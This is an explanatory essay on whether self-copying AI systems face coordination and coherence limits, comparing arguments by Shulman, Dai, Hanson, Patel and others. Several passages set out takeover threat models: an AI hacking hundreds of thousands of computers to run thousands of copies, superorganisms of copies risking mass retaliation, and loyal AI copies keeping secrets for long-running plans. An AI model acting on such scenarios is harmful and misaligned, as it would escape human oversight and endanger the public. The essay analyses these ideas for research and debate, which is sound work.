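# Would an AI that copies itself be held back by coordination and coherence limits more than humans are?

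## What copying an AI means, and what limits human organisations

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots and software agents, is stored as a file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. The file can be copied exactly, so anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the same model many times at once and give each run different work. A company can't copy its best engineer, so if it wants another, it has to find, hire and train someone else.

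Suppose an AI system about as capable as a good software engineer gains enough computers to run 10,000 copies of itself, whether its developer provides them, it earns the money to rent them, or it breaks into them. The copies might do the work of 10,000 engineers, or of far fewer because they get in one another's way. It is also unclear whether they would all work towards the same goal. Economists, AI researchers and philosophers disagree about how such a workforce would behave.

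### Weights, context and copies

A copy, or instance, is one running process of a model. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains why copies do not correspond one-to-one with hardware. A provider may process one step of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, while a single chip handles several unrelated conversations in parallel. A copy is distinguished from other copies by its context, meaning the instructions, messages and files available to it while it works.

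The division between weights and context comes from the way these models run. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, applying the same weights each time. At each token it also stores two sets of numbers, one that indexes what kind of information is present and one that encodes the information itself. At later tokens, the model uses the stored index to retrieve whatever is relevant. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that in Llama 3 70B, a model at least twenty times smaller than the leading ones, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier text (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, across 100 earlier positions). Each link carries 128 numbers. Because the weights stay fixed, anything a copy has picked up since it started is held in its context and these stored numbers, and other copies don't have it unless something passes it on.

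Copying an AI can mean copying only its weights or copying its context as well. Copying only the weights and starting a new process with fresh instructions produces a worker with all the model's training but no knowledge of the current job. Copying the context too produces what *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) calls a branch, meaning two instances with a shared past. The paper recommends treating branches as separate instances, since each can act independently from then on. It also describes a merge, in which software builds a new instance out of two existing ones. Two graduates of the same course are roughly equivalent to weights-only copies, but people have no equivalent of a branch.

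When two copies branch, they have the same weights and context, but they can begin to differ within a few sentences, even on identical input. Models usually choose each token with some randomness, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a report from an AI company, showed that answers still vary with the randomness switched off. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result, and that order changes with the number of other requests the server is handling. According to *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*, a summary of the work, the company sent 1,000 identical requests to a model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different responses, which matched for the first 102 tokens and then diverged.

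A day after branching, one copy has worked on a database and the other on a payments system. They have read different files, received different messages and made different mistakes, but they still have identical weights and share the context from before the branch. A reader's comment under Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* (2020), an essay on groups of AI systems, gives a scale of likeness, from most to least alike: copies that are identical bit for bit, copies that share some memory, copies with the same weights but no shared memory, systems with separately trained weights, and systems of different design. A day's work moves a branched pair one or two steps along this scale. Retraining each copy on its own experience would move the pair further, because their weights would then differ.

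### Coordination and coherence

An agent is a copy that uses tools to work on a task over many steps. A swarm is a group of agents that can communicate while they work. Swarms are already a commercial product. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, advertises that its Kimi K2.5 model can direct up to 100 sub-agents.

Coordination cost and a lack of internal coherence are limits with different causes, though discussions of swarms often treat them as one. Coordination cost is the time and computation spent fitting work together instead of doing it, plus the errors made in the process. If two copies rewrite the same file, each unaware that the other is doing so, they have a coordination problem even if they want exactly the same result. Internal coherence is the degree to which a system's parts, or its actions over time, serve one consistent set of aims. If half the copies try to finish a program quickly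 and the other half try to make it secure however long that takes, the swarm has a coherence problem even if the copies exchange messages promptly.

Coordination problems and incoherence can each occur without the other. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, observes that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Conversely, buyers and sellers in markets have opposed interests but fit their plans together through property, contracts and prices. Coordination problems also require at least two workers, while a single worker can be incoherent. Beckmann and Butlin note that changing the prompt can radically alter how a single model behaves.

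Two copies of an AI with identical weights can have a goal in the same words and still want different things. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, reasoned that software copies of a human brain made from one saved state begin with the same motives and loyalties, though experience might later change them. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an AI agent that creates seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and ask whether the law should see one agent or eighteen. Their answer depends on goals, and some goals refer to whoever holds them. A person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. In the same way, a copy that wants to be the one to help the user does not achieve its goal when another copy helps instead.

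Training appears to determine which kind of goal a copy ends up with. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) told five open-weight models that an identical deployment was running elsewhere, with the same parameters, context, objective and preferences, and asked each model whether that deployment was itself. Fewer than 1 per cent of the answers were yes. They then trained versions of the models on 1,200 short dialogues stating that the model is its weight file, and the figure rose to 70 per cent. It was zero for versions trained to identify with the running process. Answers to a question are weaker evidence than behaviour on a shared job, but these results count against the assumption that a model treats its copies as itself by default. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, compares the situation to Pando, a grove in Utah of some 47,000 genetically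 identical aspens on one root system, which can be considered one organism or thousands depending on what one wants to know about it.

### Why human organisations slow down

The biggest firms do not keep growing until they absorb everything else, even though large firms can spread fixed costs over more output. Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, attributes this to coordination costs that rise faster than headcount. These costs come mainly from communication, conflicting interests, and knowledge that stays in individual heads.

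Each of n people can talk to n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, counting each pair once. Ten people make 45 pairs, eighty make 3,160, and the 10,000 copies in the example make 49,995,000. A hierarchy in which everyone except the head reports to one superior needs only n − 1 links, or 9, 79 and 9,999 for groups of these sizes.

The pair count is the maximum number of communication links a group can need. *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975) applies it to work in which every part must be separately fitted to every other part, unlike reaping wheat, where the workers need not talk at all. Organisations divide labour and build hierarchies to reduce the number of links they need. But Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, thought a tree-shaped hierarchy was a "barely passable approximation" to the way people on a project need to communicate,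 which is why firms add committees and task forces that cut across it. On OS/360, every programmer kept a full set of the project's documents. Within six months the set was about five feet thick, with some 150 changed pages to file each day, and the filing took a significant part of everyone's working time.

Brooks also reports figures that suggest how much communication can reduce programmers' output. Joel Aron, a manager at IBM, compared nine large programming projects. Each programmer produced about 10,000 instructions a year where there were very few interactions among programmers and among parts of the system, 5,000 where there were some, and 1,500 where there were many. The gap probably overstates the effect of communication, because programs whose parts interact heavily are also harder to write.

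The standard example of the problem is Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks called this an outrageous oversimplification, but his worked example shows how it happens. Three people have four months for a job of twelve person-months, and the first quarter of it takes them two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain, with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so only two person-months of work get done. Seven remain, and five people cannot finish them in the one month left. Splitting the job five ways instead of three also wastes some finished work and lengthens the testing. A branch of an already trained copy would skip the month of training, but the work would still have to be divided again.

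Conflicting interests are the second source. An owner wants profit, a manager may want a larger department, and a worker may want an easier week. The owner therefore pays for supervision, audits and bonuses, which would be unnecessary if all three wanted the same thing. Interests can conflict without bad faith. On OS/360, each programmer had a limit on how much memory a program could occupy. Many met it by splitting their programs into pieces that the machine fetched from disk as needed, or by pushing data into a neighbour's share. Every programmer met the target, but when a simulator of the whole system began to run, it showed one compiler processing only five statements a minute. The separate targets caused the problem, which could have arisen even if all the programmers had had the same character.

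The third source is knowledge. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of what matters is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", which the people who have it cannot easily write down. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, give the example of a café manager who has learned the tastes of the neighbourhood. Head office cannot take that knowledge from her, so it does better to leave decisions, and some of the rewards, with her. Even if every manager could report everything, nobody at head office could absorb it all. Every AI copy starts with what the model learned in training, which is stored in its weights, but what a copy learns afterwards is held in its own context, and the other copies don't have it until that copy passes it on.

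### Why the number of copies matters for a fast take-off

A fast take-off is a scenario in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to overwhelming power within months or less. One human-level system is no more dangerous or productive than one capable person, so a fast take-off needs something to multiply its power, and copying is the most direct way. Ngo makes the point by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Millions of humans together were clever enough to take over the world, though no single human was. If 10,000 copies do 10,000 people's work, a system that gains the computers to run them has the equivalent of a very large company almost at once. If the work stops going faster beyond 100 copies, the other 9,900 add little, and the system must find other work for them or wait. Brooks's rule for human projects was that the number of independent subtasks sets the largest useful number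 of workers.

### Three meanings of "more vulnerable than humans"

The claim that coordination and coherence limits hold back copies more than people can mean three different things, and evidence for one may not apply to the others.

AI copies and humans can be compared as individuals or as organisations. The first comparison is whether a single copy misunderstands instructions, loses track of its aims or wastes effort on colleagues more often than a single employee does. The second is between organisations of equal size, such as 10,000 copies and a firm of 10,000 people. The results can differ. A copy might make a certain mistake one time in a hundred where an employee makes it one time in twenty, but the copies could still form the more fragile organisation if all 10,000 make the mistake together.

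The comparison may instead be at the size an AI could reach. Suppose a firm of 10,000 people loses 40 per cent of its working time to coordination, 10,000 copies lose 10 per cent, and a million copies lose 70 per cent. At equal size, the copies do much better than the people. The million copies lose a larger share of their time than the firm does, but they do the work of 300,000 while the firm does the work of 6,000, and total output matters more for a fast take-off than the share of time lost.

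### Three views

The most expansive view is that copying multiplies capacity, because copies can share both knowledge and aims and so avoid most of what stops human organisations from growing. Shulman and Wei Dai have defended this view, and *What fully automated firms will look like* applies it to companies. Hanson and others hold that copies meet much the same limits as people, because dividing work and adapting to local circumstances take time and effort even when workers agree about everything. A third view is that copies are more fragile than people, because workers who are alike make the same mistakes at the same time.

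## The view that copying multiplies capacity

Carl Shulman worked out this view in 2010 for emulations, software models of individual human brains that could do any work their originals could. Nobody has built one, but the case is easier to follow with emulations than with AI systems because emulations would be people with familiar loyalties and weaknesses, whom an employer could copy, save and delete like files. Shulman argues that the largest gains would go to a superorganism, his term for a group of related emulations that will sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

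### Shulman's superorganisms

One gain comes from copying a worker when it is most productive. People tire, get bored with repetitive tasks, lose focus after interruptions and do nothing while asleep. An employer could save an emulation's state regularly, identify when it worked best, and start every short job with a fresh copy from that point. When the job ended, the employer would delete the copy and give its computing power to the next one. For a longer job, the employer would let one copy learn what the job requires, save it again, and use copies of the new state for the separate parts. If a programmer writes 30 lines of good code in the best hour of the day and 200 lines over the whole 24 hours, running the best hour 24 times would give 720 lines, 3.6 times as many. Shulman suggests a severalfold gain on tasks that take less than about an hour.

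He treats this as a one-off multiplier and expects more from experiments. An employer could train thousands or millions of copies of one emulation in different ways, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. The employer could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic differences. Most such changes would leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill, so the search is only practical if someone can delete the failures and reuse their computers. Some discoveries would help any emulation, while others would help only copies of the brain tested. The more discoveries there are of the second kind, the further a large family of copies of that brain pulls ahead of everyone else.

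All this requires workers who can be trusted and who do not resist deletion. Copies of a saved state begin with the same motives, so an employer can put a few through long psychological tests and staged situations, and watch their software while they respond, before making a billion more. An employer cannot learn that much about a human recruit, and what it learns about one recruit does not apply to the next. Shulman would limit how long each copy runs so that experience does not change its values. Members of a superorganism agree to be deleted after a short time, and fresh copies of the tested state replace them, without whatever the old copies had learned.

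Shulman points to views that people already hold as evidence that some emulated people might accept deletion. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a traveller survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. Someone who thinks the traveller survives might see being deleted and replaced with a copy made the night before as no worse than forgetting an evening's drinking. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death, provided that other copies carry on their commitments. The survey is weak support, as Shulman partly concedes, because the duplicate replaces the traveller, whereas an emulation may have to die for a copy that is already running alongside it. But an employer needs only one suitable volunteer, who can supply all the copies.

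Competition could then spread the arrangement. Owners make more copies as long as a skilled emulation earns more than its hardware costs to rent, so wages fall until they equal that rent. At that point, a lineage that is even modestly more productive can outbid the others for computers, and self-interested emulations that live on their wages can no longer afford to run.

Shulman also imagines a war between two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first destroys the other completely, but retaliation kills 90 per cent of the attacker's own population. Self-interested individuals would be deterred, because each would face a 90 per cent chance of death. A superorganism would also lose nine members in ten, but it would replace them once it had built new hardware, and for its members this would be no worse than the deletion and replacement that happen on an ordinary day. Shulman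 cites models in which an economy of emulations doubles every few weeks. Growing back from 10 per cent takes a little over three doublings, so with a doubling time of three weeks the superorganism would regain its former size in about ten weeks, if the retaliation left it able to grow at the usual rate. The example concerns coherence rather than coordination, because a group whose members don't object to dying can take enormous risks even if they work together badly.

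Copies of the same tested state could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force that all share one ideology, with perhaps one official for every other resident. Shulman thinks such a government could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Two superorganisms that distrust each other could also police a treaty with inspection teams made up of copies from both sides. If the inspectors regularly revert to a saved state, neither side needs to fear that they will pass its secrets to the other.

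In a talk at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) extended the argument to intelligent software in general and compared the resulting groups to social insects and multicellular bodies. A designed AI may gain less than an emulation from running at its peak because, as Sotala (2012) notes in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, it might be built without boredom, and so would already have part of that benefit. The experiments carry over more directly, since an AI could also test modifications on thousands or millions of its copies.

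Wei Dai compares his argument with Shulman's and expects AI copies to form larger groups than emulations could. An employer who picks the best emulation for each job ends up with many people whose values differ. Copies of an AI could each specialise in a different field, and Dai thinks they would probably still share the same values.

### Firms whose workers want the same thing

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (June 2019), Dai argues that a company whose workers were all loyal copies of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could grow much bigger than human firms do. AGI means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Firms gain from size by spreading their fixed costs, but also in other ways. For example, a network becomes more useful to each customer as others join it, and two monopolies that merge can stop overcharging each other.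 In human firms, rising coordination costs eventually cancel these gains. Dai argues that loyal copies would avoid almost all the coordination costs that come from differences in values.

Besides supervision and audits, those costs include the effort workers spend looking committed, and habits that everyone dislikes but nobody can profitably abandon alone. People with different interests also can't rely on one another to tell the truth. Dai gives the example of a monopolist. If the monopolist knew what each buyer would pay, it could charge each one a penny less, and every worthwhile sale would go through. But buyers have reason to understate the figure, so the monopolist sets one price and loses some sales. Suppose a firm makes a component for $10 and sells it for $20, and another firm has a use for it worth $14. The sale doesn't happen, and the two firms together forgo $4. Two copies with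 the same aims would report the $10 and the $14 honestly and make the exchange.

Sotala reaches a similar conclusion from the economist Mancur Olson's work on free riding. When a result benefits everyone whether or not they helped, each member of a large group has reason to leave the work to others, since one person's contribution makes a negligible difference. Minds without self-interest would have no such reason and would need no system for punishing defectors.

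Dai had earlier considered AIs that cooperate by merging their utility functions, the formulas by which they would rank every possible outcome. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, he argues that every copy only needs to try to do what one person wants, and that person could be the company's chief executive. Sharing this goal also avoids the Kilimanjaro problem, because a copy that wants the chief executive's plans to succeed is as satisfied by another copy's work as by its own.

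The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had already made many of the same points as Dai's post. Bostrom also argued that an AI system with loyal parts could keep secrets more easily, since it would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to poach or bribe. It might therefore be better than a human organisation at carrying out long-running secret plans, as well as at producing things cheaply.

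In the same discussion, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said that he had struggled in large companies because their plans were too large and complex to understand easily, not because he wanted something different from the company. Loyal workers might have the same trouble. Dai replied with an arrangement from Robin Hanson, in which each division runs like a separate company and a chief executive looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating them. Divisions with shared aims could charge one another efficient prices, so a merger would still bring some gain without everyone having to learn a master plan. Shah became more convinced that conflicting interests are the larger problem. Dai still had some doubt, because he could not find out why Hanson thought groups with identical values would coordinate badly.

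Neither of them quantifies the share of coordination losses that conflicting interests cause, and the size of the effect depends on that share. Suppose each worker loses a share of working time that rises in proportion to the number of workers and reaches half at 10,000. Total output then peaks at 10,000 workers, who do the work of 5,000. Beyond that point, adding a worker reduces the others' output by more than the new worker produces. If conflicting interests cause three quarters of the loss, removing them moves the peak to 40,000 workers doing the work of 20,000. If they cause 99 per cent of it, the peak moves to a million workers doing the work of 500,000. The limit rises in both cases but still exists, unless something like the divisions arrangement also stops the remaining losses from growing with size.

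Dai expects some governments to see that a country could nationalise its productive resources, place them under copies of one AGI loyal to a leader or a small group, and out-compete countries that refused to do the same. In the discussion, he acknowledges as a historical warning that many intellectuals once expected, on theoretical grounds, that central planning would outperform markets.

### Copies that pool what they learn

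Loyal copies still learn different things in different places. In *AGIs as collectives*, Richard Ngo expects developers to copy even a single AGI many times to get more work done, and to let the copies communicate when the work is to produce new knowledge. He suggests that if the copies cooperate, it may be useful to treat the group as one "collective AGI". Each member is generally intelligent, so it can change roles as the work changes. The group can also redesign its rules for sharing information and settling disputes, which is much easier than redesigning a mind.

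Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, is more cautious than Shulman or Dai about how coherent such a group would be. Its members may have conflicting goals, which would make it less goal-directed than a single AGI of equal intelligence. He also thinks a person with a brain twice the normal size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together, because the parts of one brain work together more efficiently. He still considers the duplication and cooperation of AGIs one way AI could come to far exceed human intelligence, alongside AGIs learning from one another and improving their own training.

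The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the boldest claims about shared knowledge in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He imagines a Google in which copies of an AI chief executive replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and answer every customer. The firm could also copy whole teams, so a group that had worked well together on one project could start a thousand others with its complementary skills intact. Human companies can't reproduce themselves this way. Following the essayist Gwern Branwen, Patel argues that this is why the economy isn't full of companies descended from the best ones.

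Copying only spreads what the original already knew, but Patel also expects the firm to gather what its copies learn. A central AI would send out specialised copies and absorb their experience through summaries, direct edits to its weights, or the internal numbers that models use to represent information. One copy could send those numbers to another without turning them into words, and Patel predicts "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". If he is right, Hayek's argument against central planning is much weaker, because head office could receive and absorb an AI café manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood intact.

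*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, describes one way for copies to pool experience. Training calculates, from each batch of examples, a small change to every weight in the model. Copies with identical weights can each calculate changes from their own experience, then all apply the average, so that every copy learns from what happened to the others. People can't do anything similar because no two brains have matching connections to adjust. The report cautions that when one copy's experience is replayed to another, the record of someone else's decisions may lack what the learner needs to work out cause and effect.

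Genewein and colleagues also expect flatter organisations. Human firms have many layers partly because a manager can take in only so much information, whereas an AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee. Messages would then reach employees without a chain of managers shortening them. But they think larger groups will need more coordination, which may quickly bring diminishing returns. They also leave open how much a group of near-identical language models can gain beyond doing more work in parallel. Human groups benefit from specialists with different skills, and giving copies different instructions may not make them different enough to get the same benefit.

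Ronald Coase's theory of the firm holds that firms grow larger as the cost of arranging work inside them falls. Patel therefore expects automated firms to become much larger than today's, though he doubts that one must absorb the whole economy, because a firm's internal plans need an outside test, which market profits and losses provide. He also thinks that removing conflicts of interest inside the firm would worsen the conflict between managers and shareholders, because AI managers would know everything about the business and shareholders almost nothing. He adds that the communication bottleneck he wants to remove may be useful, since fitting a thought into a limited number of words forces the speaker to find what matters in it. He gives only 25 per cent odds that his description of how such firms will work is roughly right.

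### One training run for every copy

Copies also share a single training cost, an advantage that does not depend on how well they cooperate. Raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years when Sotala wrote, and each additional worker costs as much again. An AI developer pays for training once, however many copies it runs, so it can spend far more on training a model than anyone could sensibly spend on educating one person.

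In *Train once, deploy many* (Epoch AI, 2025), Erdil and Besiroglu, who also helped develop Patel's essay, turn this into an argument about growth. They divide a developer's computing power into T, the amount used to train a model, and I, the amount used to run it. Doubling I allows twice as many copies to run, which they assume produces twice the output. Doubling T produces a better model, which gets more output from each unit of computing power used to run it. Since every copy benefits from the same training, the two improvements multiply.

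Their example compares four models. The computing figures are in units of 10^26 arithmetic operations, and output is relative to model A.

| Model | Training | Running | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Model D uses twice as much computing as model A and produces four times as much output. This follows from two assumptions. First, for a given amount of training compute (T), output is proportional to the compute used to run the model (I). Second, a developer can cut T by a factor of x without losing output by raising I by a factor of x^c. Output is therefore proportional to I × T^c, and doubling both I and T multiplies it by 2^(1+c). The example sets c at 1, which is about what Epoch AI's earlier work suggests, though with substantial uncertainty. If c were 0.5, model D would produce about 2.8 times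 as much as model A.

Erdil and Besiroglu illustrate where this could lead with an imagined economy in which AI systems make computer chips and use every new chip either to train better models or to run more copies. Each doubling of chips and training then raises the growth rate as well as the output. With c at 1, chips split equally between the two uses, and both chips and accumulated training starting at 1, the equations give an infinite stock of chips after about 3.14 units of time. This can't happen in a real economy, and Erdil and Besiroglu call many of the model's assumptions unrealistic, including that chips never wear out. They also expect the trade-off between training and running to hold across only a few orders of magnitude and to fail at some point, since producing a word must take some minimum amount of calculation.

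For a workforce of copies, the most important assumption is that output grows in proportion to the number of copies. Coordination losses could weaken this relationship, even with c at 1 and the rest of the model unchanged. If doubling the number of copies of the same model multiplies output by only 1.74, model D's advantage over model A falls from four times to about three. If doubling them multiplies output by only 1.41, model D produces exactly twice as much as model A for twice the computing, so returns are no longer increasing. The argument therefore holds if coordination losses are moderate, but not if they are severe.

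The number of copies could become very large. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, higher spending and more efficient software together multiply the effective supply of computing by about ten each year. After ten years at that rate, there would be enough computing to run 10 billion copies for every one that can run today, which is more than the number of people on Earth. Even if spending stopped growing, they expect the computing cost of a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

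An AI that broke into other people's computers might not have to wait for prices to fall. Sotala estimated in 2012 that a digital mind could run 12,000 copies of itself if it took over about 350,000 computers, as many as were in the largest known networks of hacked machines. He assumed that home computers would be a hundred times as powerful as they were then and that each copy would need 10^13 operations a second. The estimate divides the total computing power by the amount one copy needs, so it leaves out any loss from spreading the work across slow connections.

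### What the case assumes

The argument that copying multiplies capacity has four premises: copies share goals, can communicate with little overhead, stay sufficiently alike, and can divide the work among themselves. Its defenders rely on these premises to different degrees.

Shulman's and Dai's arguments depend most on the copies sharing goals. Shulman would secure shared goals by testing a saved state before copying it. Dai would make every copy loyal to the same person, which assumes that developers know how to produce such loyalty. Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation doesn't require shared goals, and would hold even if a million copies served a million customers with opposed interests.

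Patel's firm, in which a central AI absorbs what everyone else learns, depends on easy communication. Dai's argument can work with less of it if divisions mostly run themselves. Shulman's argument requires copies to stay alike only for the short time that each one runs. Patel's requires them to stay alike for much longer, because his copies specialise and keep learning but must still understand one another's internal numbers. That may become harder the more they specialise.

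All of these arguments depend on work that can be divided, but they cover this condition the least. Answering a million separate customers can be divided almost perfectly, but designing one computer chip can't, because engineers can't settle some parts until others have taken shape. Brooks's limit, the number of independent subtasks, would apply to chip design no matter how loyal the copies are or how quickly they communicate.

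## The view that copies meet the same limits as people

Robin Hanson replied to Shulman's paper in *Shulman On Superorgs* (October 2011), which separates two of the paper's arguments. The general one is that coordination brings huge gains and shared values make it easier with little downside, so competition should favour groups whose members share values. The narrower one is that emulations can share values especially easily. Hanson rejects both. He thinks organisations of emulations might be somewhat larger than today's, but denies that they would grow to cover a whole civilisation. Many companies already employ more than 10,000 people, so even if Hanson is right about civilisations, a workforce of 10,000 copies could still run smoothly.

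### Wanting the same thing and acting together

Hanson distinguishes value sharing, in which members of a group want the same outcomes, from action coordination, in which their actions fit together. He agrees that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubts that a group needs much value sharing to get them. Shared values are also not enough, because soldiers who all want to win can still arrive at the same bridge and leave another undefended. Hanson writes that many other factors affect coordination, but doesn't name them.

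Some candidates appear in Hanson's own writing about companies. *Whence Scale Diseconomies?* lists four reasons, from the economist Oliver Williamson, why large firms lose efficiency. Employees struggle to understand what the company is doing and how their work contributes, senior managers are less accountable to shareholders and staff, bonuses stay small or encourage the wrong behaviour, and each new layer of management distorts the information that passes through it. Loyal copies would need no bonuses, and the managers among them would need little supervision. But copies would still have to understand the plan, and information would still be lost as it was summarised from one layer to the next.

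The work itself may also require coordination, whatever the workers want. *When Coordination Is Avoidable* (Ju, 2026) takes a criterion from the theory of distributed computer systems. Under this criterion, workers must coordinate to get a correct result when new information can overturn a conclusion one of them has already reached. Suppose 100 copies search a program for bugs and add what they find to a shared list. Each can add to the list without consulting the others, because finding a new bug never removes an old one. But before deleting code that seems unused, a copy must check with the other 99, because one of them may have just written something that uses it. People and copies face this requirement equally. The time each check takes could differ greatly between them, so the criterion identifies where copies must coordinate but not how much coordination slows them down.

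Even copies that are honest with one another face the technical problem of sharing what each one knows with all the others. In the discussion under *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai expects this to be a much smaller obstacle than conflicting values, though he gives no estimate. Rohin Shah moved towards Dai's view after Dai pointed him to *Firm Inefficiency*, Hanson's list of wasteful habits in business. The list includes punishing people who bring bad news, rejecting outside ideas because nobody inside can take the credit, and letting departments keep secrets from one another. Hanson's working explanation is that these habits benefit particular people and the coalitions behind them.

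Copies loyal to one person would have no coalition to serve, so the list supports Dai. But it is weak evidence about how much coordination work is due to coalitions, because Hanson was collecting practices that look wasteful, and the hours that honest colleagues spend explaining things to one another mostly look like ordinary work. Only his entry on excessive meetings comes close to counting those hours.

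Hanson also asked why large firms don't already use the arrangement that Dai borrowed from him, in which each division has its own accounts, a manager with the same incentives as a chief executive, and shares that track only that division's value. He suspects that chief executives could do this but won't, because leaving the divisions alone would weaken their claim to high pay. If he is right, the obstacle is again self-interest, and an AI chief executive loyal to the owners could remove it.

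Shah thought that a parent firm would still lose a way of learning which methods work, because its divisions survive or fail together, whereas independent firms that do a job badly go out of business. Dai answered that head office could still keep separate accounts and close a division that lost money. Shah accepted this, except where a division was the only supplier of what it made and head office could not replace it. He guessed that the loss would be small in any case.

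### Loyalty in small groups and large ones

Hanson also points out that values tend to be better integrated in the parts of one brain than in the members of a family or species, and in a team or firm than in a nation. Successful groups often enforce loyalty on a small scale but achieve much less of it on a large one. If size itself caused this pattern, copies would face the same difficulty as people.

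But the members of these groups never had identical values. A nation has to build loyalty among people with different parents, jobs and beliefs, while Shulman's copies would start with the same values. Multicellular life, which Shulman mentions as a parallel, is a closer comparison. The some 30 trillion cells in a human body descend from one fertilised egg and carry nearly the same genes, and they cooperate far more closely than the citizens of any country. Size alone therefore doesn't prevent cooperation among near-identical members. Bodies do have to police their cells, since a cell whose genes change can multiply at the body's expense and become a cancer.

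Hanson expects a similar problem for minds, because finding and removing differences in values could take a lot of resources. Shulman proposes testing a saved state before copying it, which is easier than testing people because the tester can inspect the software directly. The results apply to every copy when it starts, so the testing effort per copy is tiny. They apply less well as the copies gather experience, since 10,000 copies that work separately for a month end up in 10,000 different states. Testers may also be unable to interpret the software, even if they can read every number in it.

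Hanson argues that making emulations more loyal to their teams would probably weaken them in some other way, such as by reducing their mental agility, because genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to work in loyal teams. This is plausible if evolution has already found the best balance between loyalty and other traits. But human ancestors almost never had exact copies of themselves as teammates, so natural selection had little opportunity to produce minds suited to working with them. The argument is weaker still for an AI not modelled on a human brain.

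### Adapting to different jobs

Shulman's general argument would be strongest if a mind's values were like a small file that copies could keep unchanged while they learned different skills. Hanson thinks Shulman pictures values this way, but finds it far from obvious that large minds work like that. If the parts of a large system adapt separately to local conditions, their values may change along with their skills. An emulation that spends ten years collecting debts might get better at noticing lies and also become less willing to trust its colleagues. An engineer who tried to restore its trust might make it easier to fool.

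Dai doesn't explain how copies that specialise would keep their shared values. Even if they are all loyal to one person, as he proposes in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, each copy must still work out what that person wants. A copy in sales might conclude that the chief executive wants revenue this quarter, while one in customer service concludes that the chief executive wants to keep customers for years. Both would be loyal, but they would give the same customer different offers.

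Hanson's objection that different jobs may push copies' values apart could do more than his others to make the limits as tight for copies as for people. The limits would be as tight if the copies' values ended up about as far apart as those of human colleagues, who differ from the day they are hired. Hanson has no evidence about how far the copies' values would move.

An employer could prevent the change by using only short-lived copies of one tested state, as Shulman suggests. Hanson replies that this would greatly reduce innovation, because there may be no easy way to combine what the copies learned in different jobs into a single mind. The emulation that is best on average may also be much worse at each job than a specialist. Suppose specialists in law, programming and sales each score 100 at their own job and 40 at the other two, while a generalist scores 70 at all three. A specialist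 used for all three jobs would average 60, so the generalist is the best single template, but it still scores 30 points below the specialist at each job.

With a separate template for each job, the employer recovers those points but has to keep three sets of values in agreement. In a note added to his reply, Hanson says he expects all the workers in some range of tasks to be copies of the same intensively trained emulation. He concedes that these copies would find it easier to share values and so would coordinate "a bit better", but he sees no particular reason for the benefit to extend much further.

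How much Hanson's concession covers depends on how wide the range of tasks is. For emulations, the range might be a single occupation. But developers already sell a single language model to write programs, draft contracts and answer customers, with each copy given different instructions and files rather than different weights. If one model can do most of the jobs in a firm, the concession covers most of the firm.

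Shah pointed out that Dai's argument would fail if AI took the form proposed by the researcher Eric Drexler, with many separate services, each optimised for a particular task. Those services could have conflicting aims, much as departments do. Dai agreed, and saw this as another reason to expect competition to push developers from specialised services towards general systems.

### Property, contract and trade

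Hanson thinks most of the gains Shulman attributes to superorganisms are available without shared values. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land produced too little, and more efficient farmers have often displaced them, though neither group was devoted to the other. Emulations could go further, because a copy can agree to the terms of its life before it is created. It would start with certain resources and accept that its life ends when it can no longer pay for its computing. An employer would have to select emulations that accept such terms peacefully, but Hanson expects this to require much less selection than devotion to a superorganism would.

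A superorganism would also still need the law, because even if its members never stole from one another, copies of other emulations might rob or enslave them. Hanson argues that once courts and property rights exist to prevent this, applying them among the copies of one emulation takes little extra effort. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace among people who look, talk and act differently. The parties only need to know what behaviour to expect from each other and to speak languages they can translate.

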